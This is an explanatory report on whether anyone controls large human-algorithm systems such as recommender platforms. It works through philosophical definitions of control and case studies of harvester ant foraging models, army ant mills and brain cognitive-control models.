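# Who controls a platform that no one operates: control and accountability in large human-algorithm systems

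## The claim that no one is in charge, and what control means

A recommender system is a program that chooses which videos, posts or products a website shows each visitor, and it learns what to choose from earlier visitors' choices. In 2021 the AI researchers Nello Cristianini and Teresa Scantamburlo and the philosopher James Ladyman argued that a recommender and its users together form a single agent that pursues a goal, and that none of the users can control it. They used YouTube as their recurring example and wrote that such a system has "no homunculus in charge". A homunculus is an imagined little person inside the system who watches the whole and directs it. They compared the platform with an ant colony and the human brain, whose adaptive behaviour also arises from repeated interactions among many parts.

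The claim that users do not control the platform is easy to accept, since one viewer among a billion has little influence over YouTube. The three authors also make a bolder claim about the people who build and run these systems, but they waver on it. They write that in many cases no other system, including the designer, controls such a machine, and they describe companies that cannot steer what circulates on their own platforms. Yet they close by leaving open whether the organisation that runs such a system can control its specific behaviour. This question matters a good deal, partly because it affects who should answer for the harm these systems do. Making progress on it requires establishing exactly what the authors' terms mean and then explaining what control is.

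### An agent made partly of people

An agent, in their usage, is any system that can choose among several actions and whose choice affects at least one variable in its surroundings. Organisms, artefacts and organisations all qualify. An agent is autonomous if its own internal states and processes determine its actions, in a way that depends on its present and past interactions with its surroundings. It is heteronomous if an outside controller picks its actions, like a clerk who always follows the same prescribed steps regardless of the outcome.

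A goal-driven agent is an autonomous agent whose behaviour an observer can model as choosing actions by their expected utility. For each action, the observer multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The agent tends to choose actions with higher totals. An outcome counts as the agent's goal if the agent is better than random, on average, at bringing it about, even if it sometimes fails or doesn't find the best action.

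Tim Berners-Lee and Mark Fischetti introduced the remaining term, "social machine", in 1999 in connection with the web, and the three authors shifted its emphasis. They use it to mean a machine in which people, called participants, carry out some of the subtasks and interact through a standard interface that limits what each of them can do. Assembly lines and elections with printed ballots are examples. Participants don't have to know what the whole machine is for, or even that they are part of one.

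In the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004, software pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same picture. Each types words that might describe it. The players cannot communicate and score only when both have typed the same word, so each does best by typing the word the other is most likely to type. When two people independently agree on a word, it is very likely a correct label. The players want points, but their matches also improve the labelling of the picture collection, whether or not they know that anyone wants labels.

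The 2021 paper reports that 5,000 people can accurately label more than 400 million images in a month this way, but that figure is a projection. It would require each of the 2,500 pairs to finish an image every sixteen seconds for thirty days without sleeping. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) repeats the figure but adds, more cautiously, that a four-month experiment suggested the game could label all of Google's images, and that Google licensed the idea in 2006. The argument needs only the mechanism, which is still sound.

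On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, a customer who wants a million images labelled writes instructions and sets a time limit and a reward, and the platform hands out the pieces. Workers follow the instructions and the machine as a whole does what the customer specified, so neither the workers nor the machine is autonomous. Cristianini and Scantamburlo call this design top-down and the ESP design bottom-up. They treat Wikipedia as a kind of hybrid, because its editors follow their own interests but work under guidelines that they keep debating and revising.

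On the 2019 account, the claim that users do not control an autonomous social machine is true by definition, because a machine whose participants could determine the behaviour of the whole would not count as autonomous. Researchers can therefore discover whether a given platform is an autonomous social machine, but not, as a further finding, that the participants in such a machine do not control it.

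A system can be called autonomous and still be under someone's control. *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, an earlier and longer draft of the 2021 argument by Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, gives the thermostat as a classic autonomous agent, because the temperature of the room determines which of its two possible actions it takes. Yet whoever lives in the house controls the thermostat almost completely by turning the dial. Whether a system counts as autonomous also depends on where one draws its boundary. The draft describes an excavator as heteronomous on its own, because it needs a driver, but autonomous once the driver counts as part of the system. Similarly, if the boundary of a video platform includes only the software and the viewers, the company's engineers are outsiders who may or may not control it. If the boundary also includes the company, the engineers become parts of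 an autonomous system, though they can do exactly what they could do before.

The paper also concedes that an outside designer normally sets an agent's goal, but says this need not make the agent less autonomous, since it still picks its own actions. Eels, for example, migrate to the Sargasso Sea, but each finds its own way there. The paper says outright that the video recommender pursues an externally set goal, perhaps more traffic and advertising revenue.

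Elsewhere they adopt the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does", and conclude that the relevant goals belong to neither the designers nor the participants, but emerge from the whole and may drift as new people join. It is hard to hold both positions. If a system's goal is simply its net effect, a designer never sets a goal and can only hope for an effect. The slogan also doesn't identify a single goal, because a busy system does better than random at many things at once. For example, a video site that increases viewing time just as reliably increases its electricity use, which nobody considers its purpose.

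*Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) offers a better criterion. It treats control as depending on a reference, which is a region in the space of possible behaviours that a system is set to reach or avoid. Viewing time can be such a reference, but the electricity bill is not. The paper also defines agents more narrowly than the 2021 paper does. Agents generate their own goals, whereas control systems get theirs from a designer or a selection process. By that standard, a recommender with a fixed objective would be a control system, not an agent, and it would be fair to ask who fixed the objective.

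### Two older warnings

The historian of technology George Dyson (2019) had already made the bolder claim outright in *Childhood's End*: "No one is at the controls." Programmers once controlled machines by writing their instructions. Then code began to copy itself and machines began to instruct other machines, until, in Dyson's account, it became difficult to find anyone in control. A search engine began as a map of human meaning and now defines it. In Dyson's most concrete example, once enough drivers follow the same live map, the map controls the traffic, and the only central model is the traffic itself.

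The traffic example describes a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as input and changes what the system does next. Such a loop can still have a controller. The company behind the map could give side streets a different weight tomorrow, or switch the service off, and Dyson reports no case in which a company tried something like this and failed. He also writes, some paragraphs later, that new gatekeepers rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. That fits with his claim that nobody is at the controls only if writing every instruction differs from having power over the result. The distinction seems right, and Dyson's history is mostly about writing instructions. Programmers have stopped spelling out what their systems do case by case, but it does not follow that their employers have lost power over the result.

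Nearly sixty years earlier, Norbert Wiener had made a more careful claim in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and his evidence came from programs that played checkers. Such a program used past games to adjust the weight it gave to different features of the board. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought that, to that extent, it had escaped its maker's full control.

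Wiener describes people who have controls but lack the information to use them in time. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot feel what position his body is in. The owner of a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity can stop production on any day, but he may go bankrupt under a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it is running had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really desire. His claim is weaker than Dyson's but more useful, because one can check it by comparing how fast the system acts with how soon anyone notices.

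### The little person inside

A homunculus, or inner controller, does not by itself explain why a system behaves sensibly, because the controller's own sensible behavior also needs explaining. If a little watcher in the head explains how a person steers, something must still explain how the watcher steers, and a second watcher inside the first raises the same question. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle criticized the habit of assuming such a controller. If every intelligent act had to follow from an earlier, inner act of thinking out what to do, that thinking would need an earlier act of thinking behind it, since it too can be done intelligently or stupidly. The same would be true of each earlier act, so no intelligent act could ever begin.

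Daniel Dennett drew a more constructive lesson in *Brainstorms* (1978). An inner agent ruins an explanation only when it has all the talents it was supposed to explain. A theorist may replace one clever agent with a committee of duller ones, each with a narrower job, and then break up those in turn, until the jobs at the bottom are so simple that a machine could do them. The explanation is then complete without anyone directing the whole. Dennett had been wary of inner agents since his first book, in 1969, which kept mental entities out of mechanistic explanation altogether, as Hornsby (2000) recounts in *Personal and Sub-Personal*.

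If the regress argument works, it works for every organised system, including a person driving a car. The driver controls the car even though there is no homunculus in the driver's head. So the absence of a homunculus in YouTube is no reason to think that nobody controls it. The argument only rules out answers that rely on a part with an unexplained ability to direct the whole. An operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs a system's infrastructure and can change its rules, is a different sort of thing. It is typically a company with staff and measuring instruments, and we can sensibly ask how far its abilities reach.

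The philosopher Jenann Ismael grants that many natural systems only appear to be centrally controlled. She also notes that researchers, from physics to the social sciences, now widely treat any complex dynamical system as self-organising. It is risky to carry this habit over to platforms. Ants show that order can arise without a director, but whether a given company's product has one is a separate, factual question.

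### From causing to controlling

In *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, Dennett proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. For example, a child controls a radio-controlled toy car if the child can make it take any of its normal speeds and headings at will. Control in this sense is an ability, so a driver who lets cruise control hold the speed has not given it up. A must also want something, so the moon does not control the tides, even though it moves them reliably. Finally, A only needs to be able to produce B's normal states, so the child can control the toy car without being able to make it fly.

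Control therefore requires more than causation. Dennett (2019) illustrates this in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* with remote control and ballistic trajectories. Someone who throws a stone causes its flight but can't affect it after letting go, whereas a drone pilot can keep correcting the drone's course. Participants in a recommender system are closer to the stone-thrower. Each click very slightly changes what the system will show others, but no single viewer can use clicks to bring the system into a state she chooses.

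Even if no single participant can control a social machine, a group of them may be able to. Cristianini and colleagues admit that a determined group can hijack a poorly designed one, and they list countermeasures, such as random pairing and anonymity, that keep participants from coordinating. They also describe some social machines as settling into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no one gains by changing only their own behaviour. A large number of participants who agreed to change together might still move the system to a different state.

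Operators face another difficulty, which is the best argument for the bolder claim. An operator can change the rules for participants, but usually wants to change how the whole system behaves, and the 2021 paper points out that there is no general method for finding rules that will do this. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that will produce it among self-interested players. It has succeeded with auctions such as eBay's, and it covers games like ESP. Executives of a social network who want less outrageous content have no comparable theory.

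This is a real obstacle, but it does not show that operators cannot steer. Sailors steered ships long before anyone had a theory of fluids, by watching where the ship went and correcting its course. Control engineering works on the same principle. According to Cristianini and Scantamburlo, a controller has to observe the state of the controlled system, compare it with a target and act to reduce the difference. It also has to predict, at least probabilistically, what its actions will do. An operator with good measurements and the freedom to act may manage with repeated correction, but one that measures the wrong thing, or measures it too late, has the same problem as Wiener's bottle factory.

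*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by the controller's aims rather than by the thing under control. A controller is in control if it can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. To do this, it must be able to set and reset goals, and it needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It must also have enough means to cope with disturbances, and the goals of its subsystems must not diverge too far. The paper adds that control is always relative to a particular person or group and to a particular level, so one group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. We can therefore answer whether anyone is in charge only after specifying who we mean and what they would be in charge of.

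This report uses four tests to compare systems as different as an ant colony, the brain, YouTube, Facebook and X, automated markets, blockchain protocols and networks of AI agents, because none of the definitions above is quite enough for that. Dennett's, for instance, takes A's wants as given and does not mention switching B off, which is hardly one of B's normal states. The tests were devised for this comparison. None of the writers above proposes them as a set, though Wiener touches on all four.

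- Setting the goal means deciding what the system is to achieve or increase. A passenger who gives a taxi driver an address sets the goal and touches nothing else.
- Steering means being able to move the system into a chosen state among those it can take. The taxi driver does this at every junction.
- Stopping means being able to end the system's operation soon enough for it to matter. Any passenger on a train can pull the emergency brake, though none can choose where the train goes.
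- Foreseeing means knowing in advance what the system will do, well enough to act on the knowledge. An angler with a tide table knows when the water will rise and cannot delay it by a minute.

A person can pass one of these tests and fail the rest, as the angler does, and most passes are a matter of degree. In the ESP game, the players did not choose the goal and could not stop the game by leaving. The designers wanted labels before they made the game. They wrote the rules, could shut down the server, and could work out from the rules alone how sensible players would behave. The 2021 paper's clearest example of a machine with no inner director is therefore one that its designers controlled rather well. It is also a favourable case for control, because the players' best strategy was simple enough to calculate.

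## A harvester ant colony

Nobody designed an ant colony, so it has no counterpart to the people who controlled the ESP game. Cristianini and colleagues compared a platform with nobody in charge to two natural systems, and an ant colony is one of them. Biologists know the red harvester ant, *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, especially well. It lives in the deserts of the American Southwest and eats seeds, and the Stanford biologist Deborah Gordon has spent decades studying how its colonies organise themselves. In the World Economic Forum's *Two lessons from ant colony organization*, she writes that no ant gives another instructions and that the queens, which only lay the eggs, "have no power or authority".

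Even so, a colony's survival depends on how many ants forage. Foragers lose water in the dry air, and the colony gets water back by metabolising the fats in the seeds they bring home. Sending out many ants when seeds are scarce loses water for little return, but if few go out when seeds are plentiful, neighbouring colonies take the food.

The ants don't need trails to the food, because wind and floods scatter the seeds and one ant can carry a seed. A forager almost always searches until it finds a seed and then goes straight home, so when food is plentiful, trips are short and ants return often. Returning ants drop their seeds in an entrance tunnel 5 to 10 centimetres long, where they brush antennae with ants waiting to leave. A waiting ant can smell from the other's waxy coating that it is a forager, and can tell whether it has brought food. The more often a waiting ant meets foragers with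 food, the sooner it leaves. The rate of returns therefore reflects the food supply across the whole foraging area, which no single ant has surveyed.

### The rule at the nest entrance

Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, turned this process into a short formula:

a(n) = max( a(n−1) − qD(n−1) + cA(n) − d, floor )

- n numbers short, equal slots of time. The example below uses slots of one second.
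- a(n) is the departure rate, meaning the average number of ants one should expect to leave in slot n. It starts at zero.
- A(n) is the number of foragers that return with food in that slot.
- D(n) is the number that actually leave at the end of the slot. The model draws it from a Poisson distribution with mean a(n), which gives a random whole number that varies around that mean.
- c is the amount by which each returning forager raises the rate.
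- q is the amount by which each departure lowers it. An ant that leaves is no longer waiting in the tunnel, and the next one takes a while to move up.
- d is a fixed loss in every slot, which allows for the ants' weak response when returns are rare.
- The floor is the lowest rate the model permits, since a few ants leave even when none has come back for some time.

Prabhakar and colleagues set q to 0.05, d to zero and the floor to 0.01 ants per second. Suppose c is 0.10 and one ant returns every other second. The first seven slots might then go as follows, with plausible random draws for the departures.

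| Slot | Returns A | Working | Rate a | Departures D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 − 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.15 + 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.25 − 0.05 + 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |

The rate climbs because there are too few departures to offset the returns. It levels off when the average subtraction equals the average addition (qD = cA), which makes departures c/q times as frequent as returns. Here c/q is 2 and returns average 0.5 per second, so departures settle near one per second. On average the rate closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap each second, so it gets halfway in about 14 seconds and 95 per cent of the way in about a minute. If the returns stop suddenly, the rate decays at the same pace and drops from one ant per second to the floor in about a minute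 and a half.

No ant in the tunnel knows the departure rate or does any of this arithmetic. The rate is emergent behaviour, which means behaviour of a whole that arises from the interaction of its parts and isn't specified in any of them.

### Taking the returning ants away

To test the model, the researchers ran 62 trials on 13 mature colonies near Rodeo, New Mexico, in 2009 and 2010. In minutes 4 to 7 of each 20-minute trial, they stopped returning foragers from reaching the nest. Software counted the ants crossing a line on video of the trails. Fewer ants left the nest once the returns stopped, and departures recovered, with a lag, after the returns resumed.

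The team then fed the observed returns into the formula and compared the simulated departures with the real ones. They adjusted only c. For each trial they tried values from 0.01 to 0.25, ran the simulation 200 times at each value and kept the value with the smallest average error. The best relative error averaged 0.602 across the trials and ranged from 0.237 to 4.9. So the model follows the rise and fall of foraging but doesn't predict it closely, even with c chosen to suit each trial.

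Prabhakar and colleagues also averaged c over two trials of a colony and applied it to that colony's other trials, which changed the error by 15.5 per cent. Between simulated runs, chance alone changed the error by 13 per cent when foraging was slow, but by only 2.6 per cent when it was fast. They regard these as the same range of error, which is fair for slow foraging but generous for fast foraging. The simulated departures also followed the returns more closely than the real ones did, probably because the formula leaves out factors such as nest shape. The paper calls the simulated and observed rates "reasonably similar". Carey (2012) overstated the match in the university's news report, writing that the algorithm "almost exactly matched" the ants' behaviour.

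A third year of experiments brought the data to 94 trials on 17 colonies. In *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*, Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013) found that each returning forager drew out more ants when the air was humid. Overall foraging rates were no higher on humid days, perhaps because a shortage of seeds can cancel the effect. Some colonies were consistently busier than others, but they did not differ in c. The formula therefore helps describe how a colony responds from minute to minute, but is much less useful for explaining why one colony forages more than its neighbour.

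### Closing the loop

In the worked example, two ants leave for every one that returns. The nest would run out of foragers if this went on all morning. The 2012 model avoids this problem by taking the returns as given, but in a real colony the returning ants are the ones that left some minutes earlier. Pagliara, Gordon and Leonard (2018), in *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system*, completed the feedback loop by making returns depend on earlier departures.

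In the model, each returning forager adds a fixed amount to a stimulus inside the nest, and the stimulus fades with time. Equations first used for the firing of neurons convert the stimulus into departures, where each spike represents one ant leaving. Each ant returns after a random delay that represents its search. A parameter called volatility measures how sensitive the waiting ants are to returning foragers.

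When volatility is above a critical value and traffic is light, each return triggers more than one departure, so foraging grows. It stops growing when the entrance becomes crowded and waiting ants cannot move up fast enough. Inflow and outflow then settle at the same rate and return to it after small disturbances. Below the critical value, each return triggers at most one departure, and foraging gradually stops.

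Both patterns occur in the field. On 20 August 2016, one colony held steady at about 0.25 ants per second for over two hours, while another settled at about 0.65. On a hot, dry day in September 2015, a third colony's foragers had all returned by 11 a.m., though the colony foraged steadily on a cooler, damper day that week. Conditions inside the nest barely change during the morning, so ants that have not yet gone out cannot know how hot it is outside. In the model, a forager's volatility changes after its first trip, and with suitable parameters the model reproduces the general shape of both patterns.

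This assumption is still a hypothesis, and the match with the data is only qualitative. Pagliara and colleagues also suggest that differences in volatility could explain why some colonies forage more than others. This seems to conflict with the 2013 finding that colonies did not differ in the effect of each returning forager, though the two models measure sensitivity somewhat differently.

### Leaving without deciding to leave

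Both models still assume that each ant responds to its recent contacts by staying or going. Work on another species, *Camponotus sanctus*, suggests that even this may overstate what an ant does. These ants carry liquid food in a pouch called the crop and pass it to nestmates mouth to mouth. Earlier experiments had shown that foragers go out at a rate proportional to the colony's remaining hunger, so they leave less often as the colony fills up. One explanation was that a forager decides whether to leave based on how full her crop is and how fast she is emptying it.

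Baltiansky, Frankel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency through a computationally inexpensive forager movement*, went back to the recordings to track where the foragers walked. A forager's next feeding tended to be deeper in the nest when her crop was more than about 45 per cent full, and nearer the exit when it was emptier. On this account, she drifts towards the exit and leaves when she reaches it, without ever deciding to go foraging.

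A simplified calculation shows why this matches foraging to hunger. Each nestmate takes, on average, 15 per cent of the empty space in its crop. In a starving colony the forager gives away 0.15 of a full crop at each meeting, so she needs between three and four meetings to fall from full to 45 per cent. If she takes one step per meeting and walks straight in and straight out, her visit lasts about seven steps. In a half-full colony she gives away only 0.075 at each meeting, so she goes twice as deep, stays twice as long and makes trips half as often. Her foraging rate is therefore proportional to the colony's hunger, although she senses only her own crop.

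The real ants wander much more than this, but simulations with realistic wandering gave the same proportional relationship. The simulations were less accurate about how far foragers walked into the nest. As the colony filled, this distance levelled off in real colonies but rose ever faster in the simulations. Baltiansky and colleagues also acknowledge that their older model, in which the forager explicitly decides to leave, gives very similar exit rates. To distinguish the two models, they propose putting a crowd of hungry ants between the exit and a forager that has supposedly just decided to leave. If she stops to feed them, the movement rule is the better explanation.

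### The likeness to internet traffic

Prabhakar, a computer scientist, recognised the harvester ants' behaviour from his own field. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) governs how fast one computer sends data to another. The sender splits a file into packets, and the receiver acknowledges each one that arrives. The sender slows down when acknowledgements come back slowly, because the network has little spare capacity, and speeds up when they come back quickly. A forager returning with a seed works like an acknowledgement, and Prabhakar told Carey that the two algorithms were "essentially the same".

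Both the ant colony and TCP use returns to estimate a capacity that nobody can observe directly, but they adjust their rates differently. Suen and Navlakha (2022), in *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems*, explain that standard TCP adds a constant to its sending rate while packets get through and typically halves the rate when one is lost. Each returning ant adds a fixed amount c to the colony's rate, but the number of returns is proportional to the number of ants that left one trip earlier, so the rate grows multiplicatively.

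This difference matters when several parties share a resource. If two computers send 10 and 2 packets per second over a crowded link and both halve their rates, the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 4. It stays at 4 while both increase their rates by the same constant. Repeating this cycle eventually gives them nearly equal shares. If both instead changed their rates only by multiplying and dividing by the same numbers, the first would keep five times the share of the second. Suen and Navlakha hypothesize that evolution favored multiplication in ant colonies because they compete for seeds and gain nothing by giving up their share. Their analysis assumes for simplicity that all rivals receive the same feedback at the same time.

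The 2012 formula also has no equivalent of TCP's lost-packet signal, since an ant that dies outside sends no message and just fails to return. Under TCP, each sending computer sets its own rate by following a protocol that engineers wrote and have revised several times. In the colony, no ant stores the overall rate and no queen can revise the rule.

### A circle of army ants

Following local signals can also go badly wrong. Army ants are blind and follow the scent tracks of other ants. If a group loses contact with the main column, its members may start following one another in a loop, called an ant mill. Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) describes one that the naturalist William Beebe found in the jungle of British Guiana. It was 365 metres around and in many places six lines of ants wide, and most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, as if moving to a new nest. A lap took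 each ant about two and a half hours.

Beebe's mill was not the only one recorded. *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (Schneirla, 1944) covers a mill in the open and an earlier laboratory case, and connects such circles with ordinary trail following. An ant in the circle follows the trail as it normally would to stay with its colony, and it cannot perceive that the track ahead leads back to where it is. Futility Closet says the ants march until they die of exhaustion, while other accounts say only that they may. No ant in the circle can stop the mill, though a person outside it presumably could. Harvester ants do not recruit foragers with scent trails, so the mill is a hazard of the army ants' way of life rather than a flaw in the foraging rule above.

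### Who controls the colony

Natural selection, rather than any ant, shaped the goal of the harvester colony's foraging. A founding queen lives for 20 to 30 years, and her colony's foraging habits persist from one set of short-lived workers to the next. Comparisons of parent and offspring colonies suggest that these habits are heritable, and Pagliara and colleagues report that colonies which conserve water are more likely to have offspring colonies. Selection can therefore favour some ways of regulating foraging over others. It has no intentions, and it works slowly because a queen is about five years old before she produces daughters that can found colonies. By the narrower definition in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, the colony is a control system rather than an agent, because a selection process supplied its reference.

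No ant can steer the colony's foraging, but a researcher outside the nest can do so fairly easily. A returning forager changes the departure rate slightly but cannot choose what the rate will be, much like a single viewer clicking on a video. A researcher can lower the rate within minutes by holding back returning ants. Experiments that Suen and Navlakha describe suggest that a researcher can also raise it, since waiting ants left sooner after exposure to the smell of food together with that of returning foragers. The researcher's power is limited by the number of foragers in the nest and by dry air, which weakens their response. But it meets much of Dennett's definition of control, and it requires access to the entrance rather than command over any ant.

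An outsider can also stop the foraging by preventing foragers from returning. According to Carey, if none can return for more than 20 minutes, no more foragers leave the nest. The 2012 formula does not capture this, since at its minimum rate of 0.01 ants per second, 36 ants would still leave every hour. Its field trials blocked returns for only about three minutes. Foraging also stops without interference when the day gets too hot, but no ant directs this.

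Someone who counts the returning ants can roughly predict departures over the next few minutes without knowing what any particular ant will do. Tomorrow's foraging is harder to predict. Gordon and colleagues list temperature, predators, stored food and the ages of neighbouring colonies among the things that affect it, and humidity alone did not predict the foraging rate in their data.

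## The brain

Cristianini and colleagues also compared platforms with the brain, which is a harder case than the ant colony. A single neuron, like a single foraging ant, has little information about the whole system. But harvester ants have no caste that regulates the others, whereas neuroscientists have long thought that the front of the human brain regulates much of the rest. So part of the brain could act as a controller even if there is no homunculus.

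### From one executive to an army

The idea of an inner executive came largely from patients with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* (Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers, 2014) describes how these patients have trouble organising their actions and can become impulsive or fail to respond when circumstances change. Researchers inferred that healthy frontal lobes organise actions. Psychologists then added to their models of the mind a "central executive", a component that directs attention and overrides habits when necessary.

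These models described what the executive did, but not how it did it. Zink, Lenartowicz and Markett (2021) point out in *A new era for executive function research* that the models also left open what controls the executive. This is Ryle's regress again. Around 2000, many psychologists decided to break the executive up, a strategy that resembled Dennett's committee of duller agents. One slogan of the time was "Let a hundred idiots flourish!" Studies of how people's test scores vary together suggested at least three separate functions: shifting between tasks, updating the information held in mind, and inhibiting unsuitable responses.

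Verbruggen and colleagues think this replaced one homunculus with many. Saying that a driver braked for a pedestrian because her "inhibition" worked explains very little. Their best example is the stop-signal task, in which people press a button as fast as they can but must hold back if they hear a tone. Researchers use the results to estimate how long stopping takes, and many, including Verbruggen and colleagues in earlier work, took this estimate to be the duration of an inhibition process. But the estimate also depends on how quickly a person detects the tone and chooses not to press, so someone who stops slowly may have noticed the tone late.

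One proposal is to explain action without a homunculus, an inner agent that makes the decisions, by using three simpler processes: detecting a signal, selecting an action and executing it. In the first two, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. When a person sees a carrot and some crisps, for example, evidence for eating each one accumulates at its own rate, and the person eats whichever reaches its threshold first, so no inner agent has to choose between them. The theory also has to explain, without a homunculus, how people adjust when the wrong response keeps winning.

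### A loop that raises attention

Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) argued in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* that existing theories described what control does but not what triggers it, which left control as a homunculus that "just knows" when to step in. They proposed that conflict, the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses, triggers control.

The standard example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. They are slower when the word RED appears in green ink than when GREEN does, because they read words automatically. The model of this task is a network of simple units, each with a level of activity. One unit stands for saying "red" and another for saying "green", and each inhibits the other. The ink and the word both feed activity to these units, while a separate task unit strengthens the influence of the ink.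 Botvinick and colleagues added a unit that measures conflict between the responses:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activities of two response units, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them, which is negative because they inhibit each other. The sum runs over every pair of response units, up to a constant factor. With only two units and a weight of −1, conflict is the activity of "green" multiplied by the activity of "red". It is zero when either unit is inactive and grows as both become active.

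A second formula turns conflict on one trial into control on the next:

C(t+1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

- C(t) is the strength of the control signal on trial t, which in this task is the input to the unit for naming colours.
- λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old control signal persists.
- α sets how strongly conflict changes the signal.
- β is a constant that sets the baseline.

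A simplified version shows how the loop works. Suppose the ink activates its response with strength C, and a word that names a different colour activates the other response with strength 1 − C. If the word and the ink agree, the shared response has activity 1 and the other has 0. Let λ = 0.5, α = 2.5 and β = 0.4, and let C start at 0.6.

| Trial | Stimulus | C | "Green" | "Red" | Conflict E | C on the next trial |
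|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RED in green ink | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.3 + 0.5(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.8 |
| 2 | RED in green ink | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.4 + 0.5(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.8 |
| 3 | GREEN in green ink | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 + 0.5(0 + 0.4) = 0.6 |
| 4 | RED in green ink | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.3 + 0.5(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.8 |

The conflict on trial 1 strengthens attention to the ink, so the same stimulus causes less conflict on trial 2. An easy trial then weakens this attention, and trial 4 is as hard as trial 1. The conflict unit multiplies two numbers, and the result changes the strength of an input. Attention therefore adjusts without any unit that understands the Stroop task or decides when to concentrate.

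In the real simulations, activity builds up over many cycles, and the word pathway is naturally stronger than the ink pathway. Botvinick and colleagues first added the conflict unit to three published models without changing their settings. Conflict was higher in the conditions that produce more activity in people's anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. These conditions included mismatched Stroop words, word beginnings that people had to complete, and errors.

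They then made the model adjust its control in response to conflict. In an earlier experiment, mismatched words made up 12.5, 25 or 37.5 per cent of the trials, and people showed less interference when mismatches were more frequent. The model reproduced this pattern. In a brain-scanning study by some of the same researchers, the anterior cingulate responded more to mismatches when they were rare, which is when the model implies that attention should be lax.

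This shows that a simple loop can produce the pattern, but not that the brain uses one. The researchers also had some freedom in fitting the data, setting λ to 0.95 for the Stroop task, 0.75 for a simple choice task and 0.5 for a task in which people identify a letter surrounded by distracting ones. More importantly, they decided in advance what control should do. In the Stroop model, conflict strengthens attention to colour. In the choice task, they made α negative, so that conflict reduces the readiness to respond and makes the model slower but more accurate after an error. The loop therefore explains when control increases and by how much, but not how the brain finds the right adjustment. It also doesn't explain the goal of naming colours, which comes from the experimenter.

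### Spread out or specialised

Botvinick and colleagues' model still has a division of labour, since the task unit biases the rest of the network. In Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen's influential 2001 theory, the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the frontal lobes) plays a similar role by keeping a goal active and favouring activity elsewhere in the brain that serves it.

Zink and colleagues accept that the prefrontal cortex is important, but doubt that it or any other region is in overall control. Damage to it doesn't always impair executive functions, and neither the size nor the site of the damage reliably predicts its effects. Imaging studies also show that different functions activate overlapping regions. Zink and colleagues conclude that control emerges from communication across a widely distributed network, in which any element can both control and be controlled. They build on several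 earlier proposals, including one by Eisenreich and colleagues in 2017, and point to insect swarms, flocks of birds and schools of fish. A school can change direction together because each fish follows simple rules for responding to its neighbours.

The animal examples show that distributed control is possible, but they are not evidence about how brains work. Evidence from brain damage and imaging is more relevant, and it counts against a single executive region but is compatible with several specialised regions that cooperate. Zink and colleagues' proposal also gives a special role to a pool of highly connected "hub" regions. Parts with many connections may well have more power over the whole than others, so power in a distributed network need not be equal.

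*Neural dynamics of cognitive control* (Zhou, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) reviews the case for specialised controllers. On the standard account, the dorsal anterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortices detect conflict, which retains a version of the 2001 proposal. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is thought to direct attention and working memory towards the current goal, while the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex helps select among competing responses. These areas belong to larger networks that include parietal regions and the thalamus. The striatum, deep in the brain, also sends stop signals up to the cortex through the thalamus, which poses a problem for any account in which commands only travel down from the cortex.

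Zhou and colleagues favour network control theory, which treats control as a matter of degree. It models the brain as regions joined by nerve fibres of measured strength. If one region has an activity of 2 and its connection to another has a strength of 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the other's activity at the next step. By solving such equations for all regions together, a researcher can calculate how much extra input would move the brain from one pattern of activity to another, and where and when to apply it. A region is a better controller if input there moves the whole brain more efficiently. This is close to Dennett's definition of control, except that the controller need not want anything. The calculation gives the input needed for a change, but does not by itself explain what makes the brain supply it.

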